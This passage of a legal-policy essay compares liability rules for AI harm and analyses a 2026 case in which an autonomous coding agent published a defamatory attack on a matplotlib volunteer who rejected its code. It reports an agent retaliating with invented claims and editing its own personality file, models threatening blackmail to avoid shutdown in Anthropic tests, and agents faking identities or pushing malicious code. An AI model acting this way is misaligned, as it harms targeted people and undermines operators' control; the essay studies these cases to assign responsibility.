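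Lima and colleagues found that people blamed humans more than machines, but they compared a machine with a human who had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado's first study compared a machine that hacked with a user who had only asked for money, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in a later study, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI system, even for the same action. In another study, participants also judged the developer to be an important cause. Adding the developer made them see the user, but not the AI system, as less of a cause.

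How people divide blame evidently depends a good deal on the setting. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than humans, a healthcare study in which they blamed a machine and a human about equally, and a farming study in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

Neither Lima and colleagues nor Carro and Lagnado included an animal or its owner, so their results cannot show whether people blame the user of an AI agent as they would blame the owner of a dog. A study could test this by giving some participants a story about an AI agent and others a matching story about a trained animal that steals. If participants blamed the animal's owner much more than the agent's user, a lawyer would have reason to worry that jurors were excusing users because the machine seemed to be the culprit. California's AB 316 rules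 out an AI's autonomy as a defence, but jurors may still consider it.

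## Choosing a liability rule

Once a victim has identified the person or company that controlled an AI system, courts or legislators must still choose between negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and strict liability, which does not. Each comparison people draw with AI systems implies a liability rule, so arguments about the rule often become arguments about what AI systems are like.

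| Comparison | Rule that comes with it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animal | Strict liability | The keeper |
| Domestic animal | Negligence, or strict liability for a known dangerous tendency | The keeper |
| Employee | Liability for the employee's wrongs at work, however careful the employer was | Whoever the system works for |
| Product | Liability if the product was defective | The developer |
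| Agent without intentions | The standard a human doing the same job would have to meet | Whoever designs, deploys or uses the system |

Comparing an AI system with an animal can supply a liability rule only if there is settled law about that kind of animal. In her 2018 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof examined several comparisons for autonomous weapons, including one with combat animals. Armies have used animals for thousands of years, but there is little settled law on who is responsible when an animal attacks the wrong people in a war. Accepting the comparison would confirm that the weapon acts on its own, but it would give a tribunal almost no guidance on who is responsible for the weapon's actions. The comparison with a pet dog is more useful because courts have decided many cases about dogs.

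### Strict liability for dangerous activities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI systems like keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. American courts impose strict liability for both. Blasting falls under a rule on *abnormally dangerous activities*, which are uncommon activities that can do great harm to other people even when everyone takes care. Someone can use this rule to argue for strict liability for AI development without claiming that an AI system resembles an animal.

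Weil prefers strict liability because courts usually examine too little of a person's conduct when they decide negligence. If a driver runs someone over in a large SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting. It will not consider whether the driver needed such a heavy car, or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a developer used the standard safety methods but not whether it should have released the system at all.

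Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that the people most in need of protection are often those who don't use the system. A customer whose AI agent keeps making mistakes can switch to a competitor, but someone who loses money because of another person's agent has no business to take elsewhere, so the market gives the developer little reason to protect that person.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, relies on the same rule and applies the older American test for it. Courts using that test consider how likely the activity is to cause harm, how great the harm would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Henson applies the test to a widely used program that selected patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients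 over Black ones, and concludes that the program arguably meets it. This seems a weak example, because a careful developer could have compared the results for the two groups before selling the program, so negligence might well have covered the harm.

The factor about common activities is a serious obstacle for AI, and Henson would drop it. Weil thinks training the most advanced models is uncommon enough to satisfy it, since few organisations have the necessary computing power. But Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to have models with dangerous abilities soon, and under the newer American test no common activity can count as abnormally dangerous. The court in Upper Burma refused to apply the English rule on elephants for much the same reason. Using an AI agent is already far more common than training one, so the rule for abnormally dangerous activities fits developers better than users.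 But courts have generally applied that rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, which makes it harder to apply to developers.

Henson and Weil also disagree about whether liability should have a limit. Henson wants to copy the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. The Act requires each nuclear operator to buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute up to a maximum. After an extraordinary accident, victims need to prove only that it caused their losses. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. A developer that knows its losses are capped has less reason to prevent accidents that would exceed the cap.

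### When running an agent is worth the harm

An example shows why the choice between the two rules matters. Suppose running an agent is worth 100 to its user. Reasonable care costs 10 and prevents enough harm to be worth taking. Even with that care, the agent's expected harm to other people is 120.

Under negligence, the user pays 10 for care and owes nothing for the remaining harm of 120, so the user gains 90 and runs the agent. But society loses 30, because 100 − 10 − 120 = −30. Under strict liability, the user must also pay for the harm, so the user bears the loss of 30 and stops running the agent.

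Now suppose the agent also brings benefits worth 50 to people who pay nothing for them, perhaps by finding security flaws in free software. Running it now gains society 100 + 50 − 10 − 120 = 20. Under strict liability, the user would still lose 30 by running it, because the extra 50 goes to others, so the user still stops.

| | No benefit to third parties | Benefit of 50 to third parties |
|---|---|---|
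| Negligence | The agent runs and society loses 30 | The agent runs and society gains 20 |
| Strict liability | The agent stops and society avoids a loss of 30 | The agent stops and society misses a gain of 20 |

With these numbers, strict liability gives the better result if the benefit to third parties is below 30, and negligence if it is above 30. Ramakrishnan thinks large benefits to third parties are especially likely with general-purpose models, as they were with computers and the internet. That is plausible for a model that helps doctors diagnose patients, but less so for an agent that sends advertising.

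Weil replies that if a system is worth more than the harm it does, its developer and customers should be willing to pay for that harm and carry on. This reply works when somebody can charge for the benefits. If the user could collect more than 30 of the 50 from the people who benefit, strict liability would no longer stop the agent. Where nobody can charge, Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the government subsidise the useful kinds of AI development.

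A subsidy has to depend on the decision it is meant to change. If the government paid the user 50 for running the agent, the user would gain 20 and run it. If the user received the 50 regardless, stopping would still save 30. Ramakrishnan argues that the same problem affects many smaller choices about how a model behaves. If a developer had to pay whenever somebody used its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, the model would probably refuse such questions far too often, and a general grant to the company would not change that. The government would need a separate subsidy for each useful kind of answer, which no legislature is likely to provide.

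The example assumes that a court applying negligence considers only the user's precautions, not the decision to run the agent. Ramakrishnan disputes that the law works this way. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket created a substantial risk there, "it should not be played there at all". A court that took this approach would treat running the agent as negligent when society loses 30 and as reasonable when society gains 20, and would be right both times. But it would have to estimate the agent's value to everybody, whereas under strict liability it would only have to measure the harm.

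Ramakrishnan accepts that courts do not examine every risky choice. No judge would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, although the extra miles put pedestrians at risk. He thinks judges tolerate this because society does, and that society does not tolerate the release of a potentially very harmful AI system in the same way. This is a good answer to Weil for developers, but it is less convincing for a florist who uses an email agent, because the florist's decision looks more like the truck driver's.

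This does not settle who should bear the loss. Society's net gain of 20 combines gains of 90 for the user and 50 for third parties with a loss of 120 for the victims. A person can accept that the agent should run and still think it unfair that the victims receive nothing.

### Whether one rule can cover all AI

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, gives three reasons against imposing strict liability for all harm done by AI. The first is that AI activities differ too much, since an AI-enabled treadmill is less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. The second is that negligence and product liability are flexible and have worked for many new technologies. Special legislation can also deal with possible catastrophes, and insurance can fill most of the remaining gaps. The third is that no current theory of tort law justifies a separate liability system for AI.

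The first reason weighs strongly against a rule for all AI, but neither Henson nor Weil proposes one. Henson would apply strict liability only to some uses, and Weil is concerned with the most advanced systems. The common law also avoids a single rule for all animals. The third reason would apply even to a narrower rule if it singled out AI as such. Under that rule, a pedestrian hit by a van would have to prove carelessness if a human was driving but not if an AI was. Supporters of strict liability can avoid this objection by basing the rule on a feature that matters in any activity, such as a serious risk that care cannot remove.

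Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw a clear boundary for a narrower rule that applies strict liability only to a model's abnormally dangerous abilities. Carrying out a cyberattack on a power company without human help would presumably qualify. It is harder to say whether finding flaws in complicated software would qualify, or finding them in simple software. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do and how good the reasons are for releasing them, and courts already consider both in negligence cases. Courts classifying animals have an easier task, because an animal's species is not a matter of degree.

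Misuse is another problem for a general rule of strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The rule would make the developer pay for the theft, though the model only taught programming. The closest animal case is someone who steals a well-trained dog and sets it on a neighbour, and few people would want the dog's trainer to pay.

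In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) also thinks AI requires adjustments to existing law rather than a new system. On this view, AI systems are mostly like traditional products, and difficulties arise mainly with very complex systems and those that bring large benefits to outsiders. Courts have dealt with similar problems before. It is often hard to prove that an AI system caused a loss, just as it is hard to prove that a doctor's mistake, rather than the illness, made a patient worse.

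### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns, which weakens any liability rule when the possible harm is enormous. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes. In the table, society's expected loss is the chance of a catastrophe times $200 billion, and the developer's is the same chance times $5 billion.

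| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected loss | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. But under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic one, because it costs the developer $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

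Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better here because a developer that takes more care is more likely to persuade a jury that it owes nothing. The numbers partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic programme. But no rule that only makes the developer pay for the damage could give it a financial reason to spend $200 million, because its expected loss is only $100 million even with no precautions.

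Weil proposes adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for that larger risk too. In his example, a system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Those who fell ill could sue, and the court would add a sum for the danger of releasing a system that deceives people to reach its goals. The approach depends on how often such warnings occur. Weil estimates that with 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten they would probably not be enough. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened.

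### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but thinks it asks too much of some victims. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, his family should not need an expert to explain which test the developer left out. There may also be few experts to ask, since many of the people who understand these models work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan would therefore add a *behavioural malfunction doctrine* to the law of negligence. It works in four steps:

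1. The victim proves what the model did and that this caused the injury.
2. The victim shows that the behaviour was a malfunction. One test is whether it would have been a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person had done it. Another is whether it went against a clear expectation of safety held by the user or somebody else.
3. The judge treats the malfunction as enough evidence of carelessness for the case to go to a jury, which may find for the victim without any further evidence on that point.
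4. The developer can present evidence that it took reasonable care, and wins if the jury is not persuaded that it was careless.

In a stronger version, the fourth step requires the developer to prove that it took reasonable care, so the developer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This is still not strict liability, because a developer that proves reasonable care owes nothing.

The idea comes from an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, a court can infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows otherwise. Many American states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction.

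The doctrine covers malfunctions, not every bad result. A medical chatbot malfunctions when it invents facts about a drug, but not when it suggests a reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If the storage agent deleted the client's tax records after the company had told it to leave client folders alone, that would probably count as a malfunction. If the company had told it to delete anything old, the agent would have done roughly what it was told, and the victim would need other evidence of carelessness.

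A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when care reliably prevents malfunctions. Suppose half of all agents come from careless developers, and these malfunction ten times as often as the others. Then ten out of every eleven malfunctions involve a careless developer, so it is reasonable to infer carelessness from a malfunction. If they malfunction only twice as often, the share falls to two thirds. If, in addition, only one agent in ten comes from a careless developer, it falls to about 18%, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the malfunction alone would usually be wrong. The doctrine is therefore most convincing for failures that standard precautions nearly always prevent. Ramakrishnan has mostly egregious failures in mind, but current methods for controlling AI models are imperfect, so even a careful developer may sometimes have such a failure.

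Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that starts from a similar test but imposes strict liability. The developer would have to pay if its system did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The developer would have to compensate these victims even if it proved it had been careful, which would free it from liability under Ramakrishnan's doctrine.

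### Employees

Under Lior's comparison, the person or company that an AI system works for would be liable for its wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. Even a careful employer must pay, but only if the employee acted wrongfully. In the example with 120 of harm, the user would pay and stop running the agent if the harm came from acts that would be wrongful in an employee. If the harm came from mistakes that a careful employee might also make, the user would owe nothing and keep running the agent.

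A negligence rule requires a court to decide when a machine's behavior counts as careless. One method is to compare its error rate with that of competent people doing the same job. Ramakrishnan points out that this fails if nearly all competent doctors use the same model for a diagnosis, because the model would then be compared with itself. For other tasks, there may be no suitable group of humans to compare the machine with, as when a general assistant that runs a house accidentally burns it down.

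An employer is also liable only for acts connected with the job. If an AI agent sent to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him, holding the user liable under the existing rule would be hard to justify. Under the Animals Act, by contrast, a dog's keeper cannot escape liability by arguing that the dog had been told to do something else.

### Products

If an AI system is a product, its developer is liable for harm that a defect causes. Ramakrishnan reports that American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot was one. Under American law, a producer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a single bottle. For a design defect, courts often weigh the design's risks against its benefits, much as they would in a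 negligence case. The developer in the numerical example might therefore owe nothing for the remaining 120 if no better design was available. Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make strict liability apply to many AI cases.

Product liability applies only when somebody has sold or supplied the product. If a model escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into another company's computers, there has been no sale, so the victim would have to rely on negligence. Ramakrishnan also worries about courts that judge safety by what consumers expect. In one case, a criminal made fertiliser into a weapon, and someone it injured sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. The claim failed because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. A court could similarly decide that an AI model was as safe as its users expected, even if the people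 it harmed were not its users.

European law mostly avoids this problem because it defines a defect by the safety that people in general are entitled to expect. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

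The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. However, courts must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the manufacturer refused to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to produce. The first presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, except that a manufacturer cannot defeat it merely by showing that it took reasonable care. The manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove that defence in some circumstances.

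### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that some legal rules depend on what a person intended, but current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so someone could avoid liability by giving the work to a machine. They propose judging the program's conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people behind it responsible for meeting that standard.

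Ayres and Balkin think nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a person. If a human financial adviser must put the client's interests first, a company that uses an AI adviser must do the same. If strict liability applies to a human activity, it also applies when an AI system does the work. For most activities the standard would be reasonable care, so in the numerical example the result would usually be the same as under negligence. But they think the law should also regulate the decision to use AI in the first place, which would help a court stop the agent when it does more harm than good.

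If an AI system is held to the rule that already governs humans doing the same work, nobody has to choose an animal or decide whether a machine can be careless. This approach helps less when no human does the same work. It also helps less when a machine does the work a million times faster, because a standard designed for one person may then allow a great deal of harm.

### Losses that animals seldom cause

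Animals mostly injure people and damage property, and liability rules for animals, such as those in the American Restatement and the German Civil Code, deal with those losses. If a bull smashes a shop's china, its keeper may have to pay for the china, but if it blocks the only road to a hotel for a day, the hotel will probably recover nothing for its lost bookings. Lawyers call the hotel's loss *pure economic loss* because it does not result from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

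Courts are wary of claims for pure economic loss even in ordinary negligence cases, partly because one careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. The lender could not recover the loss in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader who lets a pet parrot escape. The parrot repeats clever-sounding remarks about the markets, and someone buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader owes nothing, even if the loss was entirely foreseeable.

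AI systems often cause losses of this kind. Herbosch notes that only a small fraction of AI applications involve physical harm. An agent that tricks a stranger out of her savings has not physically harmed her or her property. She may have no claim for fraud if no person intended it, and ordinary negligence law may give her no claim against the developer. The client with the missing tax records is in a better position against the company that ran the storage agent, because the two probably have a contract. A claim against the agent's developer would be harder because the client has no contract with it.

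Emotional harm creates a similar gap. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress. American negligence law allows claims for distress alone in only a few situations, such as seeing a close relative killed, and the chatbot example is not one of them. Harm to reputation falls under defamation law, which often depends on what the speaker knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin consider a language model that responds to a question about someone by listing crimes the person never committed. They would treat the model as a badly designed product and make its designers liable if they were careless in designing or training it. A user who published the list without checking it could also be liable.

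Strict liability does not close these gaps by itself, because it removes the need to prove carelessness without adding to the kinds of loss that can be compensated. Henson limits her proposal to injuries to people, land and personal property, so the woman who lost her savings would gain nothing from it. The European directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. A family could claim for its deleted photographs, but the client could not claim for business tax records. The directive does not cover pure economic loss or damage to reputation.

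Ramakrishnan would fill part of the gap by giving developers a new duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The woman could then sue a careless developer for the fraud, and the child could sue for the distress. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, because it might make a developer liable for withdrawing an old model that users had grown fond of. He also rejects a general duty to prevent others from committing fraud, because it might make a programming teacher liable for a pupil's crimes.

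*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives some support to the narrower duty. New York's highest court let a claim proceed against a bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The bank allegedly should have known that the employee was likely to do this, and the outsider's loss was purely financial. A developer whose tests have shown that its model deceives people is in a similar position, and it made the model, whereas the bank only hired the employee.

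The duty would not cover honest mistakes. An agent that carelessly gives strangers a wrong forecast, without doing anything that would be fraud in a person, is still much like the parrot. The limits on recoverable loss also affect Krook's proposal to adapt the Animals Act to AI agents. The victims of his imaginary pyramid scheme would have lost only money, so Parliament would probably have to widen the kinds of damage the Act covers before they could recover their losses from a user as the agent's keeper.

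## One incident judged step by step

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. A volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him by name. Weinstock classes this agent as a fox, meaning it did fairly little harm and had no owner. The facts are unusually well documented, but it is still uncertain whether somebody ordered the attack.

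### The rejected code and the attack

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that people using coding agents had been sending matplotlib a surge of poor contributions, so the project required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on its own from somebody's computer. OpenClaw was about three months old at the time, having been released in November 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2026).

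The agent had responded to a task that Shambaugh wrote up for beginners. Shambaugh says he could have made the change himself in less time, but he wanted to give newcomers something to learn on. The project later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so it would not have accepted the code from anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February, evening | The agent begins 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code |
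| Wednesday 11 February | Eight hours into that stretch, the agent publishes a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh, and later a second post about its "war" on gatekeeping |
| Thursday 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his own account |
| By Friday 13 February | The agent has posted an apology, but the attack stays online |
| About 17 February | The agent's operator comes forward anonymously |

The agent claimed in its attack that Shambaugh had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice against AI. It had searched the internet for personal information about him and, he says, presented invented details as fact. The programmer Willison (2026) separately described the code request, its closure and the agent's reply, which linked to the article. Shambaugh told the radio station WTOP (*Are you ready for AI to defame you online?*) that the attack was on the first page of Google results for his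 name a day later. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

### What the operator admitted

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source software. Shambaugh published most of the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and blog often about its work, because reading a blog was easier than getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After hearing about the bad reaction, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it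 running for six days, but did not explain why it was left running.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Its only real rule, not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, was followed by "Everything else is fair game." The agent was invited to rewrite the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

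Outsiders can't check much of this, because the operator is still anonymous, the file could be a fake, and they have no record of the messages between operator and agent. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". It is also unclear which model wrote the attack, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

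Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. His best evidence is the activity record, which shows the account working at regular intervals day and night. That is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have ordered the attack in a single message that left no trace in the record.

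Some journalists were more sceptical. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" AI agent, and the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) uses "allegedly" in its title for the case. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found a template on the agent's blog with blanks for the day's topic and insight, and concluded that the agent seemed to have instructions to write in that personal style. This fits the operator's statement but does not show that anyone ordered an attack.

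### Fox or dog

If the operator's statement is true, somebody had set the agent up, could send it messages and could switch it off. Weinstock was then wrong on both points when he told the Harvard Gazette that the agent "was no longer controllable and didn't have an owner". It was more like a dog whose owner lets it out every morning without a collar. Shambaugh did not know who the owner was.

Calling the agent a dog would not settle the case either, because the known-propensity rule depends on what the operator knew and should have expected. The "low danger" half of Weinstock's label is also doubtful. Before the attack, the agent could search for information about anyone and publish whatever it wrote. It could have done far more damage if the victim had been less prepared or if it had accused the victim of a crime.

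### What the operator could have foreseen

Negligence does not require anyone to foresee the exact act, and nobody could have predicted this article about this volunteer. Even a writer who had already warned about such agents recalls, in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, thinking it would be "insane" for anyone to set one up to stalk a person and write a hit piece.

A hostile post about some reviewer was much easier to foresee. The agent submitted code to strangers, who often reject submissions. It had instructions to blog about its dealings with them and a personality file that encouraged it to push back. Nobody read its posts before they went online. Anyone who considered these facts together had reason to expect a public quarrel eventually.

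The operator could reply that the file was mild. The same blogger called it "a very tame configuration", and Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. This is a fair point, but the file was tame only by the standards of a chatbot whose answers one person reads, and telling a program to have strong opinions is riskier when it publishes them.

Harm to someone's reputation was the most foreseeable harm, since language models are known to invent facts. Three months earlier, *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) had reported half a dozen American libel claims in two years over content from AI tools.

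If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, the operator may not have known about them. But the file was about a page long and included an instruction for the agent to tell the user about any change. The operator could have found the lines by reading the file occasionally, so a court could find that the operator had constructive knowledge of its contents. OpenClaw's makers also had some reason to expect trouble, because they used the default file to encourage agents to have opinions and be resourceful before asking, and allowed them to edit their own personalities. The companies that trained the models knew less about this particular agent than the operator or OpenClaw's makers did.

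### What people knew by 11 February

The closest warning came from Anthropic's tests in 2025, in which models trying to avoid a shutdown threatened to reveal extramarital affairs, among other things. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, but the results still showed that a model might use personal information against someone who obstructed it. However, a private threat to avoid shutdown is different from a public attack over rejected code, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of this kind outside a laboratory.

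People were also generally uneasy about OpenClaw agents. A week before the attack, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) warned that a social network for AI agents might be risky. MJ Rathbun had spent time on that network. A careful hobbyist therefore had reason to supervise an agent, but no specific reason to fear retaliation.

Later events count against people who run similar agents now, though not against this operator. Malwarebytes describes an agent that, about a month after the attack on Shambaugh, complained publicly about being banned. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) discusses agents that created fake human identities during a British security test. Carrier Management (2026) reports that an agent used a second account to press another project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

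Once the agent reported the reaction to its article, the operator had actual knowledge of what this agent might do, like a keeper whose dog has just bitten someone. The agent is not known to have attacked anybody else in the next six days, but the first attack stayed online.

### Who could have prevented or stopped it

The operator had most of the relevant control, and precautions would have taken little effort. The blog was there to let the operator follow the agent's work, and a private log would have done that equally well. If the operator wanted a public blog, the agent could have held back any post that named a person until the operator had read it.

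The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. This is rather like fencing off one's own flower beds from a dog but leaving the front gate open. These precautions suggest that the operator had thought about what the agent might do wrong.

In a comment on GitHub, the agent argued that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. It also argued that a boss who reprimands an employee afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. The reverse is true, since earlier guidance might have prevented the attack. The operator could also have switched the agent off. The agent's account went quiet only after the operator had come forward and Shambaugh had asked for a shutdown.

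Others had less control. The operator rotated between different companies' models, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack for someone using their websites, so better training might have helped. But he points out that some OpenClaw agents run on models anyone can download, which no company can switch off. GitHub hosted the account and the blog and could have removed them, but Shambaugh asked it to keep the account as a public record.

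### Which decisions deserve blame

In the most likely version of events, the operator did not act out of malice but still deserves some blame for letting an agent publish unchecked articles about strangers. The operator deserves more blame for leaving the agent running and the article online after learning what it had done. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it, which would be a poor reason to expose someone else to a risk, particularly someone who never agreed to take part.

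If the operator ordered the attack, the operator bears a different kind of blame, for using the agent to harass someone, much as a person might set a dog on a neighbour. The agent's independence is then irrelevant. Whether the operator gave that order matters a great deal to a judge who has to decide what the operator intended. Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario does not matter, because either way personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace, and this is true as a warning to the public.

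The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) objects that safety researchers have an incentive to find machine autonomy and that humans build and manage these systems. These points could both be true even if nobody ordered the attack. They are a reason to look for the human decisions involved, and the operator's statement describes several.

In *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, Spiers criticizes the wider industry for rushing out autonomous agents without thinking hard about what could go wrong. She borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance", which refers to practices that people come to accept because nothing bad has happened yet. This criticism seems fair to OpenClaw's makers if they could easily have required approval for public posts by default. But it doesn't excuse an operator who was told nothing false about the product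 and chose not to supervise it.

### What Shambaugh could recover

Shambaugh would probably recover nothing under a rule copied from the Animals Act. Before 11 February, the operator apparently did not know of any tendency to retaliate, so the claim would fail on condition (c) unless a court treated OpenClaw agents as a dangerous species. Even then, the rules on animals cover injury and damage to property, and Shambaugh's loss was to his reputation.

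A negligence claim would face a similar problem. Shambaugh could make a good case that the operator was careless, but courts mostly leave harm to reputation to defamation law. California's AB 316 would stop the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy if California law applied, but Shambaugh lives in Denver and has not published what he knows about the operator's location.

That leaves defamation. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* (2023) says that an American claimant must show that the defendant made a damaging false statement of fact to a third party. The claimant must also prove fault, which can be negligence or recklessness about the truth, or the stricter standard of "actual malice". Negligence is often enough when the victim is a private person, so the UK Human Rights Blog goes too far in saying that American law requires intent.

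Much of the attack would not meet the requirement of a false statement of fact. Calling someone insecure or prejudiced is mostly opinion, and it was partly true that Shambaugh closed the request because it came from an AI agent. His claim would have to rest on the details the agent invented.

He would then have to show that the operator published them. Harrison (2026), a lawyer who advises broadcasters, tells them in *Industry Views* that an AI can generate a sentence but "You are the one who makes it public." Here the agent both generated the text and made it public, but the operator had told it to run a public blog and answer people without asking first. A court could reasonably treat that as authorising what it published.

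Fault should be easier to prove. Harrison thinks that failing to check an AI-generated accusation against readily available sources may be enough, and this operator checked nothing. Actual malice would be much harder to prove, because it requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and the operator had not read the article.

The result might be different in Canada. According to Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a claimant there does not have to prove that the defendant was careless or meant any harm, and a court may hold someone liable for what their AI tool writes. On this point, an agent's operator could already face a stricter rule than the owner of a dog with a clean record, without any comparison between AI and animals.

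Shambaugh's damages are uncertain. He worries that a future employer will ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version, but he has not reported losing any work. He answered the attack within a day or so and thinks his response has worked for now. A claim against the companies that trained the models would be even weaker. Harrison knew of no controlling appellate decision holding a developer liable for defamation just because its model had generated a falsehood.

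### How different facts would change the result

If the operator had already seen the agent attack another reviewer, the known-propensity rule would make the operator strictly liable for any loss the rule covered. Carelessness would be easy to prove, and an American court might find recklessness, since the operator would have known that the agent made up accusations and let it keep publishing. This comes close to what happened. If the agent had attacked a second volunteer on 14 February, that person would have had a much better case than Shambaugh.

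If nobody could trace the operator, the operator would owe the same amount but Shambaugh couldn't collect it, and in that respect the comparison with a fox fits quite well. A court might order GitHub to hand over its records, but these might not identify an operator who used a false name and a borrowed internet connection.

The technology site Ars Technica published an article on the attack that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh treats this as an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to hold to account. He calls for rules that would make operators liable and let people trace agents to their owners.

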